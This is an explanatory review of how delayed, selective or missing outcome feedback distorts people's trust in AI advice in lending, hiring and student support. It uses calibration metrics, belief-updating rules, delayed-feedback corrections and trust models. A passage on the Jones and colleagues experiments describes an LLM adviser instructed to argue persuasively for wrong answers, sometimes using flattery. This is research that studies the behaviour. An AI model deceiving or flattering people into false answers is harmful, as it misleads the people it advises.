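# Delayed outcomes and trust in AI decisions: how late feedback causes over-trust and under-trust, and what shortens the wait

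## Trust, reliance and the wait for an outcome

People learn how far to trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system partly by seeing how its advice turns out. In lending, hiring and much everyday advice, the outcome comes late, only for some decisions, or never. A loan officer who approves an applicant on an AI system's recommendation may wait years to learn whether the borrower repays. The outcome delay is the time between such a decision and when the person who relied on the AI learns the outcome. During that time the case is unresolved, meaning the officer has made the decision but does not yet know whether the AI was right. Someone who works on unresolved cases for a long time can come to trust the system more or less than it deserves.

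Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, took up trust in automation decades before today's AI systems existed. Its researchers mostly studied pumps, plant controllers and flight simulators, where an operator could watch a fault happen. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) point out in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that much of that work grew out of structured tasks with fairly stable feedback loops. The field's vocabulary also applies to AI advice, but people who use that advice often don't get the same kind of feedback.

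### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting, adjusting or rejecting the AI's advice. Trust doesn't fully determine reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may doubt the controller but use it anyway because she doubts herself more.

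*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reported trust in an AI with their reliance on it. The study asked 300 online participants to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant reviewed the records of 15 second-year students and judged whether each student was on track to graduate or likely to drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for each student and was correct for 11 of the 15. Participants' answers to a trust questionnaire afterwards correlated only weakly with how often they had followed the AI. They were never told whether their decisions were correct, so the result describes people with no knowledge of outcomes. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies and concluded that a drop in reported trust does not reliably bring an equal drop in reliance. The evidence for this is limited, since only one of the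 six studies deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Still, asking staff how much they trust a system is a poor way to find out how they use its advice.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is for the task. Over-trust is trust above that level, and under-trust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust below it. Their example of over-trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of under-trust comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

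One wrong piece of advice that a person accepts is not proof of over-trust. Someone who always follows a system that is right nine times in ten will follow it into the tenth case as well, and may have no better policy. To tell over-trust from bad luck, a researcher needs to compare what people believe about the system with its record over many cases. *Learning to Trust* (2026) does this for an AI that attaches a confidence figure to each answer. On every trial participants judged whether the AI's answer was correct. The analysis sorts the trials into 11 bins by the AI's stated confidence, rounded to the nearest tenth, and computes

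$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{11} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_{AI}(B_m) - \text{acc}_{human}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of trials in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of trials. The term $\text{acc}_{AI}$ is the share of the AI's answers in the bin that were right, and $\text{acc}_{human}$ is the share that participants believed were right. ECE stands for expected calibration error, and an ECE of zero means perfect calibration.

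Binning the trials matters because under-trust and over-trust can cancel out in an overall average. Suppose that in 60 of 100 trials the AI is right 90% of the time and people believe it 70% of the time. In the other 40, it is right 50% of the time and people believe it 80% of the time. Overall, both rates are 74%, which looks like perfect calibration. But the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24, because it adds the under-trust on the AI's strong cases to the over-trust on its weak ones.

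### Where an outcome enters

Lee and See explain how trust leads to action using a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. The loan officer believes that the system picks out borrowers who repay, and so becomes ready to count on it, which is trust. The officer then intends to follow its recommendation on the next file, and finally approves the loan, which is reliance.

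When the borrower repays or defaults, the officer has new evidence about the system. This evidence first affects her belief about the system, which is where the sequence begins. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle, in which the result of an action changes the beliefs that led to it. If the result takes a year to arrive, an officer who decides ten applications a week makes some 500 further decisions before the first outcome can correct her.

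Until outcomes arrive, the officer has to base her belief about the system on other information. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's performance (what it has done) from trust based on its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it for). Early on, people have seen little of the system's performance, so they rely on its stated purpose, its reputation and what colleagues say. In one experiment Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, and gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. A long wait for outcomes prolongs this early stage, so the officer may have used the system for a year and still know it mainly from what others say.

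Trust also has its own lag, distinct from outcome delay. In the simulated plants that Lee and his colleague Neville Moray studied in the 1990s, operators' trust kept falling for some time after a fault occurred and recovered gradually once the fault was gone. A first-order differential equation fitted this pattern, with a fault's effect largest immediately and then decaying exponentially. Time-series models of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. This lag starts when the operator sees the fault, whereas outcome delay is the time before she can see it. Adjusting trust quickly does not help during outcome delay, because she has no evidence yet.

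### What counts as outcome feedback

Outcome feedback is information about how a case turned out after the decision, which shows whether the AI was right. Experiments usually provide it by showing the correct response after each case, the form described in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026). Experimenters can do this immediately because they already have the answer. Outside the laboratory, the outcome has to happen first, and then somebody has to report it. Either step can account for most of the delay.

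A vendor's claim that a system is right 90% of the time is an average over other people's cases. Fer and colleagues note that a system with a 90% success rate may have failed systematically on one class of case, and a user who often meets that class would be wrong to trust the overall figure. People also use probabilities differently when they have experienced them. Berger and colleagues cite research in which people who experienced a task's probabilities through repeated trials decided much as probability theory recommends, while people who only read a description did not.

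In *Learning to Trust*, participants became better calibrated as they gained experience over the trials, even when the AI's confidence figures were systematically distorted or inverted, so that high stated confidence went with wrong answers. The experiment compared kinds of distortion but did not vary how long people waited to learn the correct answer.

A score can count as outcome feedback if it covers the person's own decisions. Fer and colleagues had 53 volunteers search for soldiers in 30 images per session with an AI's help. The next day, they gave one group its own score, the AI's score and the score of the final decisions. These scores were summary feedback, which reports real outcomes as a batch.

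Outcome delay begins after a person makes a decision, so it is also different from the time an AI takes to reply, which passes before the decision. Designers sometimes lengthen the reply time on purpose. Spillner and colleagues describe a family of techniques called cognitive forcing, one of which withholds the AI's suggestion for a while in the hope that users will think for themselves first.

### How outcomes arrive

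Some outcomes are visible immediately. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, gives the example of a driver who turns the steering wheel and sees the car change direction, and writes that feedback is immediate for most small actions of this sort. A driver who lets an assistance system steer can judge it in much the same way on each curve.

Other outcomes do arrive, but late. In the student support task, an adviser who accepts a prediction about a second-year student has to wait until the student graduates or leaves, which for students who do well means the rest of the degree. A five-year loan can default in its last months. The delay in the soldier-search experiment was only a day and was the same for every group, so the experiment compares kinds of feedback and cannot show what a longer wait would do.

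An employer that uses a test or an AI system's ranking to choose among applicants sees how the people it hires perform, but never how the rejected applicants would have performed. This problem is called selective feedback, and lenders and courts face it too. Employers also have to wait for the outcomes they do see, because new hires need time to show what they can do.

People who take personal advice may never find out whether it was right. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, and leaves, finds out what happened next but not what staying would have been like. Reliance can still grow without that knowledge. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed chatbot users over several sessions and found that they came to see the chatbot as more useful and took more of its advice. The increases were small (standardised effects of 0.12 and 0.08), and they don't show that the advice was good. *Do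 People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) shows the risk of relying on advice without feedback. In that study, a model that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right, unless people received explicit feedback on their answers.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth proposed a more general way to ask whether people will learn the right lessons from experience. He calls a learning environment kind if people receive accurate and timely feedback on their judgements, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. People in a wicked environment can grow confident in judgements that are wrong.

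His best-known example is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before its symptoms were clear. The physician felt patients' tongues, predicted typhoid, and was always right, because his hands were carrying the disease from one patient to the next. He had plenty of feedback, but all of it falsely confirmed a skill he did not have.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the idea more exact by comparing the information in the setting where a person learns with the information in the target setting, where the person applies the lesson. Its example is a personnel manager who selects applicants by a test. The environment is kind if the test predicts job performance perfectly or with some random error. It is wicked if the firm never hires low scorers, because the manager then learns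 only from high ones. It is also wicked if the pool of applicants has changed without her noticing, or if new hires do well because they receive excellent mentoring. The worst case is that she judges applicants by something unrelated to performance, such as physical appearance.

This list leaves out delay. The framework covers which information reaches the learner, but not when. Under it, a firm that waited five years to learn exactly how every applicant would have performed would still be in a kind environment. That environment would not be kind under Hogarth's earlier definition, which requires timely feedback. The two versions are easier to reconcile because a wait can produce the mismatches the later framework describes. The cases resolved by a given date may differ from those still open, which would leave the manager learning from an unrepresentative sample. By the time the outcomes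 are in, the applicants may also have changed, or the vendor may have replaced the AI model that made the predictions.

Faster feedback would not remove the other things that make a learning environment wicked. In the student support scenario, staff can give extra help to students whom the AI predicts will drop out. If the help works, those students graduate and the AI's warnings look like mistakes, whether the adviser hears in a week or in three years. Prompt feedback also doesn't help much if the task is close to random. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that the worth of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on the expert's opportunity to learn it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, similarly call for immediate, accurate feedback on a predictable task.

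Direct evidence on feedback timing comes from outside AI research. In one experiment in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, people learned to sort items into categories. Those who got feedback immediately averaged 82% correct, compared with 74% for those who got it later. The true gap may be wider, because the analysis excluded 17 people in the deferred group and three in the immediate group who never reached a minimum standard.

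Education research has mixed findings on delayed feedback. Fer and colleagues cite findings that it can improve long-term memory, since wrong answers have time to fade and learners see the material again at intervals. Trust in an AI system, however, requires estimating how often the system is right, which is a different task from remembering a corrected answer. Research on AI advice has hardly tested how delay affects that estimate. Berger and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten gave participants outcome feedback in any condition, and none experimentally varied whether participants received it, let alone how long they waited.

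## How unresolved cases distort an AI system's apparent record

Much of the effect of delayed outcomes on trust comes from which cases a user can count. She judges an AI system by its apparent record, the share of correct decisions among the cases whose outcomes she has seen. Delay keeps that record short and out of date, and it can also make the system look better or worse than it is.

A hypothetical lending office makes 50 decisions each working day on an AI system's advice and learns each outcome 250 working days later, about a year. By the time the first outcome arrives, the office has made 12,500 decisions. If the system is wrong one time in ten, about 1,250 of them are mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. The backlog then stays the same size, because 50 new cases join it every working day as 50 old ones resolve. Halving the wait would halve the backlog. If the system gets worse one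 morning, the office will make another 12,500 decisions before the first affected outcome comes in.

### How a belief changes as outcomes arrive

Two simple rules describe how a person might revise her belief about a system. Let $T$ be the probability, in her view, that the system's next recommendation is right, and let the outcome be 1 if a recommendation turned out right and 0 if it turned out wrong. The first rule moves the belief part of the way towards each outcome:

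$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{old}} + a\,(\text{outcome} - T_{\text{old}})$$

The learning rate $a$ lies between 0 and 1. With $a$ = 0.05, a person who starts at 0.8 goes up to 0.81 after a success and down to 0.76 after a failure. Psychologists call this the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

The second rule, the Beta-Bernoulli count, treats the starting belief as if it came from earlier cases. A starting belief of 0.8, weighted as 10 cases, counts as 8 successes and 2 failures. Each real outcome adds one to the successes or the failures, and the updated belief is the successes divided by the total.

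Suppose a loan officer starts with that belief, but the system is right only 60% of the time. After 100 resolved cases, she has added 60 successes and 40 failures, so her belief is 68/110, or 0.62, which is close to the true rate. If none of the 100 cases has resolved, her belief stays at 0.8.

She may also treat the absence of bad news as evidence of success. If she has heard of no complaints or defaults and counts all 100 silent cases as successes, her belief rises to 108/110, or 0.98. This is further from the truth than her starting belief, and she is more confident in it because it carries the weight of 110 cases instead of 10. The error can persist even after the 100 real outcomes arrive. If she adds them to the successes she had assumed, she gets 168/210, which is 0.80 again. To reach 0.62, she would have to remove the assumed successes.

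Like the other rule, the count moves the belief towards each outcome, but by a fraction that shrinks as evidence builds up, from 1/11 for the officer's first case to 1/110 for her hundredth. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, used this count as a benchmark. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI assistant and stated after every trial how likely it was to be right next time. To find out how many cases each starting belief was worth, the researchers asked participants beforehand what they would think after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the count would have moved them. At that pace, the loan officer's belief would still be about 0.71 after 100 resolved cases. Biswas and colleagues showed everyone the correct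 answer immediately, so any slowing caused by delay would be in addition to what they measured.

### Which outcomes surface first

A wait that is the same for every case slows learning but doesn't bias it. If 5% of the successes and 5% of the failures have surfaced so far, the officer sees few cases, but she sees them in the right proportion. The trouble starts when successes and failures surface at different speeds. Let $r$ be the system's true reliability, $s$ the share of its successes that have surfaced and $f$ the share of its failures. Among the resolved cases, the system then appears to be right in a proportion of

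$$\frac{r s}{r s + (1-r) f}$$

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. If an officer has learned the outcomes of 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures, she sees 720 successes and 20 failures, and the system looks 97% reliable. If she has instead learned of 20% of the successes and 80% of the failures, she sees 180 successes and 80 failures, and it looks 69% reliable. The odds of success she sees are the true odds, 9 to 1, multiplied by $s/f$, where $s$ and $f$ are the shares of successes and failures she has learned about. This ratio is 4 in the first case and ¼ in the second.

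In lending, failures often become known before successes. A borrower can default on a five-year loan in the third month, but the lender can't be sure until the fifth year that the loan will be repaid. An AI system that recommends approvals will therefore tend to look worse than it is while its loans are early in their terms.

People can over-trust some of an AI system's predictions while under-trusting others. For example, if an AI warns that a student will drop out, the warning could prove right within a month, but it can be proved wrong only when the student graduates. The timing is reversed when the AI predicts that a student will graduate. An adviser who judges the system by resolved cases would therefore trust the warnings too much and the predictions of graduation too little, even if both were equally reliable.

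The bias also changes over time, and a user can mistake that for a change in the system. Suppose the lending office makes its 50 decisions a day with a system that is always 90% reliable, and that failures surface after 50 working days and successes after 250. On day 250 the office has seen about 1,000 failures and no successes. The apparent reliability is 64% on day 300, 84% on day 550, and 88% on day 1,050. The system seems to improve for four years although its reliability is constant, and an office that stopped using it in the first year would never see the later figures.

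### Correcting for unresolved cases

Leaving out the unresolved cases doesn't remove this bias, because the resolved cases are unrepresentative. Instead, the office has to count every decision from a period old enough that nearly all its outcomes are known. On day 300 of the example, that period is the first 50 days. Of the 2,500 decisions made then, 2,250 succeeded and 250 failed, which gives the correct success rate of 90%. But this figure leaves out the 12,500 decisions the office has made since.

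Online advertisers face the same dilemma on a shorter timescale. They want to predict which clicks will lead to a conversion, such as a purchase, which can come weeks later. In a dataset from the advertising company Criteo that *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) uses, about 59% of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread over a long period. If advertisers wait 30 days for final results, their predictions are badly out of date, but if they count every click that hasn't led to a conversion after a day as a failure, they miss about 41% of conversions.

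Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) offers a way to use recent cases without waiting for every outcome. It uses one model to predict whether a user will convert and another to predict how long conversions take. A user who has been silent for longer than the predicted delay counts as a non-conversion, but a case too recent to judge doesn't count against the advertisement. *Display advertising* (2017) describes these recent clicks as censored, a term from survival statistics for cases where observation ends before the event can be ruled out.

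The reasoning carries over to other outcomes that either happen or don't, as *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) points out for its own version of the method, which estimates the eventual outcome and the delay together. For loans, let $p$ be the share that will eventually default and $F$ the share of those defaults that surface within a given time. The chance that a loan which has been silent for that long will still default is

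$$\frac{p\,(1-F)}{1-pF}$$

If 10% of loans eventually default and half of those defaults happen in the first year, a loan that hasn't defaulted after a year still has a 5.3% chance of defaulting. A loan officer should therefore count it as slightly less than a full success.

All of this depends on knowing $F$. Suppose the AI recommended 1,000 loans that are now a year old, and 50 of them have defaulted. If half of all defaults surface in the first year, the office can expect 100 in the end, which would make the AI right on 90% of the loans. If only a quarter surface that early, the office can expect 200, which would make the AI right on 80%. The office can't tell which is true from the 50 defaults alone, so it has to learn the pattern of delays from older loans that have run their course and assume that the new loans will follow it.

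That assumption is unreliable even in advertising, where data are plentiful. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that the pattern of delays differs between advertisers, has a long tail, often fits no standard family of curves and can change over time. A lender would have a similar problem if borrowers in a recession began to default sooner than earlier borrowers did. The correction also assumes that every case would eventually show its outcome, so it can't establish whether a loan the office never made would have been repaid.

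These methods were built to train computer models on incomplete data. An officer can't see a corrected figure in the outcomes that reach her, so someone in the office would have to calculate it and tell her.

### When the vendor replaces the model

Even a correct record may be about a system that is no longer in use. Suppose the vendor replaces the lending model every 125 working days while outcomes still take 250. The first outcome from version 1 arrives on day 250, just as version 3 goes into service. From then on, each outcome comes from two versions earlier, and the office never sees one from the version it is using. A version that stayed in service for 300 days would yield 2,500 outcomes while still in use, all of them in its last 50 days.

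An office that relies on the system's past record will under-trust the current version if each version is better than the last. If an update has made the system worse for the kind of applicant the office sees, the office will over-trust it for a year.

The two updating rules respond very differently when a new version replaces the system. Suppose version 1 was right 60% of the time and left 6,250 outcomes in the record, and its successor is right 90% of the time. After the successor's first 50 outcomes, the Beta-Bernoulli estimate has risen only from 0.600 to 0.603. After all 6,250 of the successor's own outcomes, it has reached only 0.75. The rule with a fixed learning rate of 0.05 reaches about 0.88 within the first 50. It quickly reduces the weight of old cases, which helps when the system has changed. However, its estimate keeps fluctuating by about five percentage points either side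 of the true accuracy, however much evidence comes in.

An office could avoid mixing the results of different versions by starting a new count for each one. But if outcomes take longer to arrive than a version stays in use, its count will be empty until after it is retired, unless the office uses an early substitute for the final outcome.

Users probably carry some of their trust in an old version of an AI system over to a new one. Biswas and colleagues had each participant use the same assistant for three tasks: checking grammar (30% accurate), planning travel (60%) and answering questions about pictures (90%). Participants whose belief in the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. The experiment changed the task and not the model, so it is only indirect evidence about upgrades. Some carry-over is sensible if the versions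 have much in common, but a user who has seen no outcomes from the new version can't tell how much is sensible.

### What published trust models assume about timing

Most mathematical models of how trust rises and falls with experience take the machine's performance as an input. Fer and colleagues, whose own model uses next-day feedback, object that users may learn how the machine performed much later or not at all.

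The model that Lee and Moray published in 1992 is among the earliest. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe the experiment behind it. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust at the end of each trial. The model predicts trust on trial $t$ as

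$$T_t = \phi_1 T_{t-1} + A_1\,(P_t + \phi_2 P_{t-1}) + A_2\,(F_t + \phi_3 F_{t-1}) + a_t$$

Here $P$ is the plant's performance, $F$ records whether a fault occurred, $a_t$ is random noise, and the other symbols are weights fitted to the data. Trust therefore depends on its own previous level and on performance and faults in the current and previous trials. The model has no term for an event that happened 250 days ago and has only now become known.

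It also has no value for "unknown". In the plant, $F$ = 0 meant that there had been no fault. In a lending office it would often mean only that no fault had surfaced, so anyone who entered a zero for each unresolved loan would be counting it as a success. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the plant operators monitored the automation more often when they did not trust it, and this monitoring could show them whether their doubts were justified. A loan officer with doubts about a loan has to wait to see whether the borrower defaults.

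The Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), which Xu and Dudek published in 2015, works on a much shorter timescale. It revises its estimate of a person's trust every few seconds, using a drone's current performance and the change since the last estimate. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, tested it on 21 people who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines and roads, and who could take over the controls. For one participant, trust on a scale from 0 to 1 rose by 0.0064 for every three seconds of good flying. It fell by 0.0118 when the drone first failed and by a further 0.0089 for every three seconds the failure lasted. Such rapid updates make sense only if the supervisor can see the failure as it happens.

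OPTIMo also uses the person's behaviour to estimate trust. If the supervisor takes over the controls, the model lowers its estimate of her trust. This could keep working through a long outcome delay, because people continue to accept and override advice while they wait. However, it would show how much someone trusts the system, not whether the system deserves that trust.

This second source may also explain why two comparisons of the models disagree. In Xu's data, OPTIMo predicted people's trust ratings with a typical error of 0.12 to 0.16, compared with 0.32 for a version of the Lee and Moray model that Xu fitted to each person using the drone's failures. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) used data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials, and gave the models only the drones' successes and failures. OPTIMo then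 had the largest error, 0.139, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.072 for Guo and Yang's own.

Guo and Yang's model is a Beta-Bernoulli count with one change. A success adds a weight $w^s$ and a failure adds a different weight $w^f$, and for most participants failures weighed more. As a result, trust settles at

$$\frac{r\,w^s}{r\,w^s + (1-r)\,w^f}$$

and not at the true reliability $r$. With weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, which Guo and Yang use in an example, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.78, even if the person sees every outcome at once. Unequal weights also interact with the order in which outcomes surface. When successes surface first and the system looks 97% reliable, the extra weight on failures brings trust down to about 0.94, which is closer to the truth by luck. When failures surface first and it looks 69% reliable,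 trust drops to about 0.47.

Guo and Yang are the most open of these modellers about timing. Their listed limitations include the assumptions that results are "immediately available after a task" and that the robot's ability is constant, and they leave delayed results to future research. A lending office violates both assumptions if it waits a long time for results and updates its model frequently.

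The model in *Learning to Trust* also has unequal learning rates, but the rate is not always higher for failures. It applies the Rescorla–Wagner rule to a person's baseline trust in the AI and to how much attention the person pays to its stated confidence. When the AI was overconfident, its errors changed baseline trust faster than its correct answers did (learning rates of 0.46 and 0.29). When it was underconfident, correct answers changed baseline trust faster (0.51 against 0.14). People seem to have learned most from whichever outcome was more informative about the AI's bias. If those outcomes also take longer to surface, the most useful evidence would arrive late.

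Participants in that experiment got feedback immediately after each of 50 judgements, and the paper predicts that learning would be harder if the truth came late or never. One possible reason, based on the model's equations, is that a person adjusts how much weight she gives the AI's confidence by combining the outcome with the confidence figure for that particular case, which is easy a second later and hard after a year. Without outcomes, neither quantity changes from its starting value. Participants initially believed that the AI was right about 65% of the time when it stated 50% confidence, but with undistorted confidence figures it was right only half the time.

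## Reliance with and without knowledge of the outcome

Experimenters can imitate the longest possible outcome delay by never telling some people how their decisions turned out, then comparing them with people who find out immediately. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues made this comparison with a conversational AI adviser.

### Five conversations with an AI adviser

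All four experiments used much the same procedure. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The questions were so hard that people did about as well as if they had guessed. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the researchers instructed it to argue for a particular answer.

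The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. It always agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so participants couldn't judge its quality by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed. The share of participants who then switched to its answer shows how much they relied on it.

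In one experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of them adopted the adviser's answer if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had never been right. Among another 128 students, who followed the same procedure but were never shown the correct answers, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

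These two experiments took place at different times, and both ended on a question the participant was unsure about, which made persuasion easy. A larger experiment avoided both problems by randomly assigning 420 students to see the correct answers or not, and by ending on the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. About half the students saw only a one-line message with the adviser's answer instead of having conversations. The table shows how many students switched to the wrong answer at the end.

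| | Adviser right in all four earlier cases | Adviser wrong in all four earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

People failed to tell the two advisers apart. The difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't show that they preferred the bad one.

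In the conversations, feedback lowered reliance on the bad adviser from 48% to 21% and raised reliance on the good one from 38% to 67%. Everyone in that 67% gave up a correct answer they had been sure of, so the students with feedback and a good adviser did worst on the last question. Their reliance was still reasonable, because the adviser had been right all four times before.

It is harder to explain why 61% of students followed an adviser they had just seen fail four times. A strong starting belief could be part of the reason. The loan officer in the earlier example, whose belief of 0.8 carried the weight of 10 cases, would still put the chance of a correct recommendation at 8/14, or 0.57, after four failures in a row. But it can't be the whole reason, because the students rated this adviser's reliability at only 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were unsure of their own answers, and the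 adviser could always produce an argument.

These numbers come from a short and somewhat artificial interaction with the adviser. It covered only four cases, and the students were not paid for correct answers, which may have made them more willing to go along with the adviser. Unlike an ordinary lending or hiring system, the adviser was also instructed to defend false answers as persuasively as it could.

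### What people use in place of outcomes

Some students were not shown the correct answers and ended on a question they were unsure about. Their reliance showed no clear trend from one conversation to the next, and at the end it was about as high as among students who had seen a good adviser succeed four times. Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in LLMs starts high and that people lose it only when they see errors.

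In the last experiment, 263 adults from an online panel took advice from either an LLM or another participant, without being told which, and all of them saw the correct answers. When they disagreed with the adviser in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, 83% of those advised by the LLM switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those advised by a person. After the LLM had given four correct answers, 90% switched, which was not significantly higher.

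That comparison is slightly unfair, because the LLM argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last. An exploratory analysis that corrected for this put the starting level of reliance at 74%. Reliance then rose by 16 percentage points if the LLM had been right every time and fell by 19 if it had been right half the time. This weakens the claim that people only lose trust in an LLM. The evidence that reliance starts high is much stronger, and a person who starts with high reliance and sees no outcomes has little reason to rely on the LLM less.

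People may also trust an AI's answers because they are fluent, even without evidence that they are right. No experiment here isolates fluency, but 42% of students in the larger experiment switched to the wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line message. A conversation also lets the adviser give reasons, respond to doubts and flatter. In the transcripts, an adviser that flattered the participant in its opening message was more likely to succeed, but flattery wasn't assigned at random, so it may not have been the cause.

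Conversations also gave people some chance to notice errors. In the first four conversations without feedback, students who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. There was no such difference with one-line messages. In the fifth conversation, students who had resisted the bad adviser's false answers still relied on it as much as anyone else did. Across the experiments, people who were 50% confident in their answer were about equally likely to accept a true or a false argument against it, while people who were 90% confident were about 17 points more likely to accept a true one. People often ask for advice because they are unsure, which is when they are least able to detect a false answer.

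In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied another substitute for outcomes, the AI's agreement with the person's own view. They name long delays as one reason feedback may be missing, with college admission and long-term investment among their examples.

In their first experiment, 301 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. For each case, a worker made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. The first 20 were cases on which most people feel confident, but the majority was wrong on six. The researchers varied how often the AI agreed with the majority on these cases (40%, 70% or 100%) but kept it right on 14 of the 20. The AI that always agreed was wrong on the same six cases as the majority. The AI that agreed on 40%, or eight cases, was right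 on those eight and on the six the majority got wrong, also a total of 14.

The workers never learned any outcomes. They then judged 10 more cases, on which every version of the AI gave the same predictions. Workers whose AI had agreed with them most switched to its answer more often than workers whose AI had agreed least, by about half a standard deviation. They also believed it was more accurate, although it wasn't, and relied on it more even when it was wrong.

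Agreement is a useful clue in some conditions. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, a person is right with probability $h$ and an AI with probability $r$, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement $A$ is

$$A = hr + (1-h)(1-r), \quad\text{which gives}\quad r = \frac{A + h - 1}{2h - 1}$$

If a loan officer is right 80% of the time, agrees with the system on 74% of files, and makes errors independently of it, the system is right 90% of the time. But an officer who believes she is always right will set $h$ = 1, conclude that the system is right only 74% of the time, and under-trust it. She will over-trust it if it has learned her biases, because their errors are then no longer independent. It could agree with her on every file and be right on only 80% of them, and she would think it was perfect. She can't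 easily correct either mistake while she waits for outcomes, because she also needs them to learn her own accuracy. She may also stop looking for mistakes when the system agrees with her. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which agreement with an AI's conclusion reduced scrutiny of its reasoning.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin gave 466 workers a simple form of summary feedback. After the first 20 cases, they told each worker that the AI had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. Workers who were told 80% relied more on the AI, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a significant effect on their reliance.

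Workers' reliance depended on their own confidence as well as on how often they agreed with the AI. In another experiment without feedback, Lu and Yin varied how confident people were likely to be in the cases where the AI agreed or disagreed with them. Disagreement on cases they felt sure about lowered reliance, but only among workers who had also agreed with the AI on other cases they felt sure about. People may use confident disagreements to look for obvious mistakes. This result is less secure than the others because Lu and Yin had to drop almost a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

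### How one outcome affects the next decision

The experiments so far measure reliance mostly by whether a person switches to the AI's answer. When the advice is a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default, people can also move part of the way. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, measured this with the weight of advice:

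$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\text{initial prediction} - \text{final prediction}}{\text{initial prediction} - \text{AI's prediction}}$$

Suppose a person first puts the chance of an event at 40% and the AI puts it at 80%. If she then says 70%, she has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the AI, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if she ignored the AI, 1 if she adopted its figure, 1.25 if she went past it to 90%, and −0.25 if she moved away from it to 30%. The weight of advice measures reliance, although Ahn and colleagues call it behavioural trust.

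The two experiments had 1,511 participants in total. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 12 couples from speed-dating events would want a second date, then went through the same couples again and revised the estimates with an AI's predictions. Some participants learned what the couple had decided after each revised estimate. Some also saw a chart that explained which factors the AI had used, either in general or for that couple.

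Feedback increased the weight people gave the AI's advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments (95% confidence intervals of 0.16 to 0.44 and 0.10 to 0.44). The explanations had no reliable effect. Feedback improved the accuracy of people's final estimates in the first experiment but not significantly in the second, even though the AI was better at the task than most participants.

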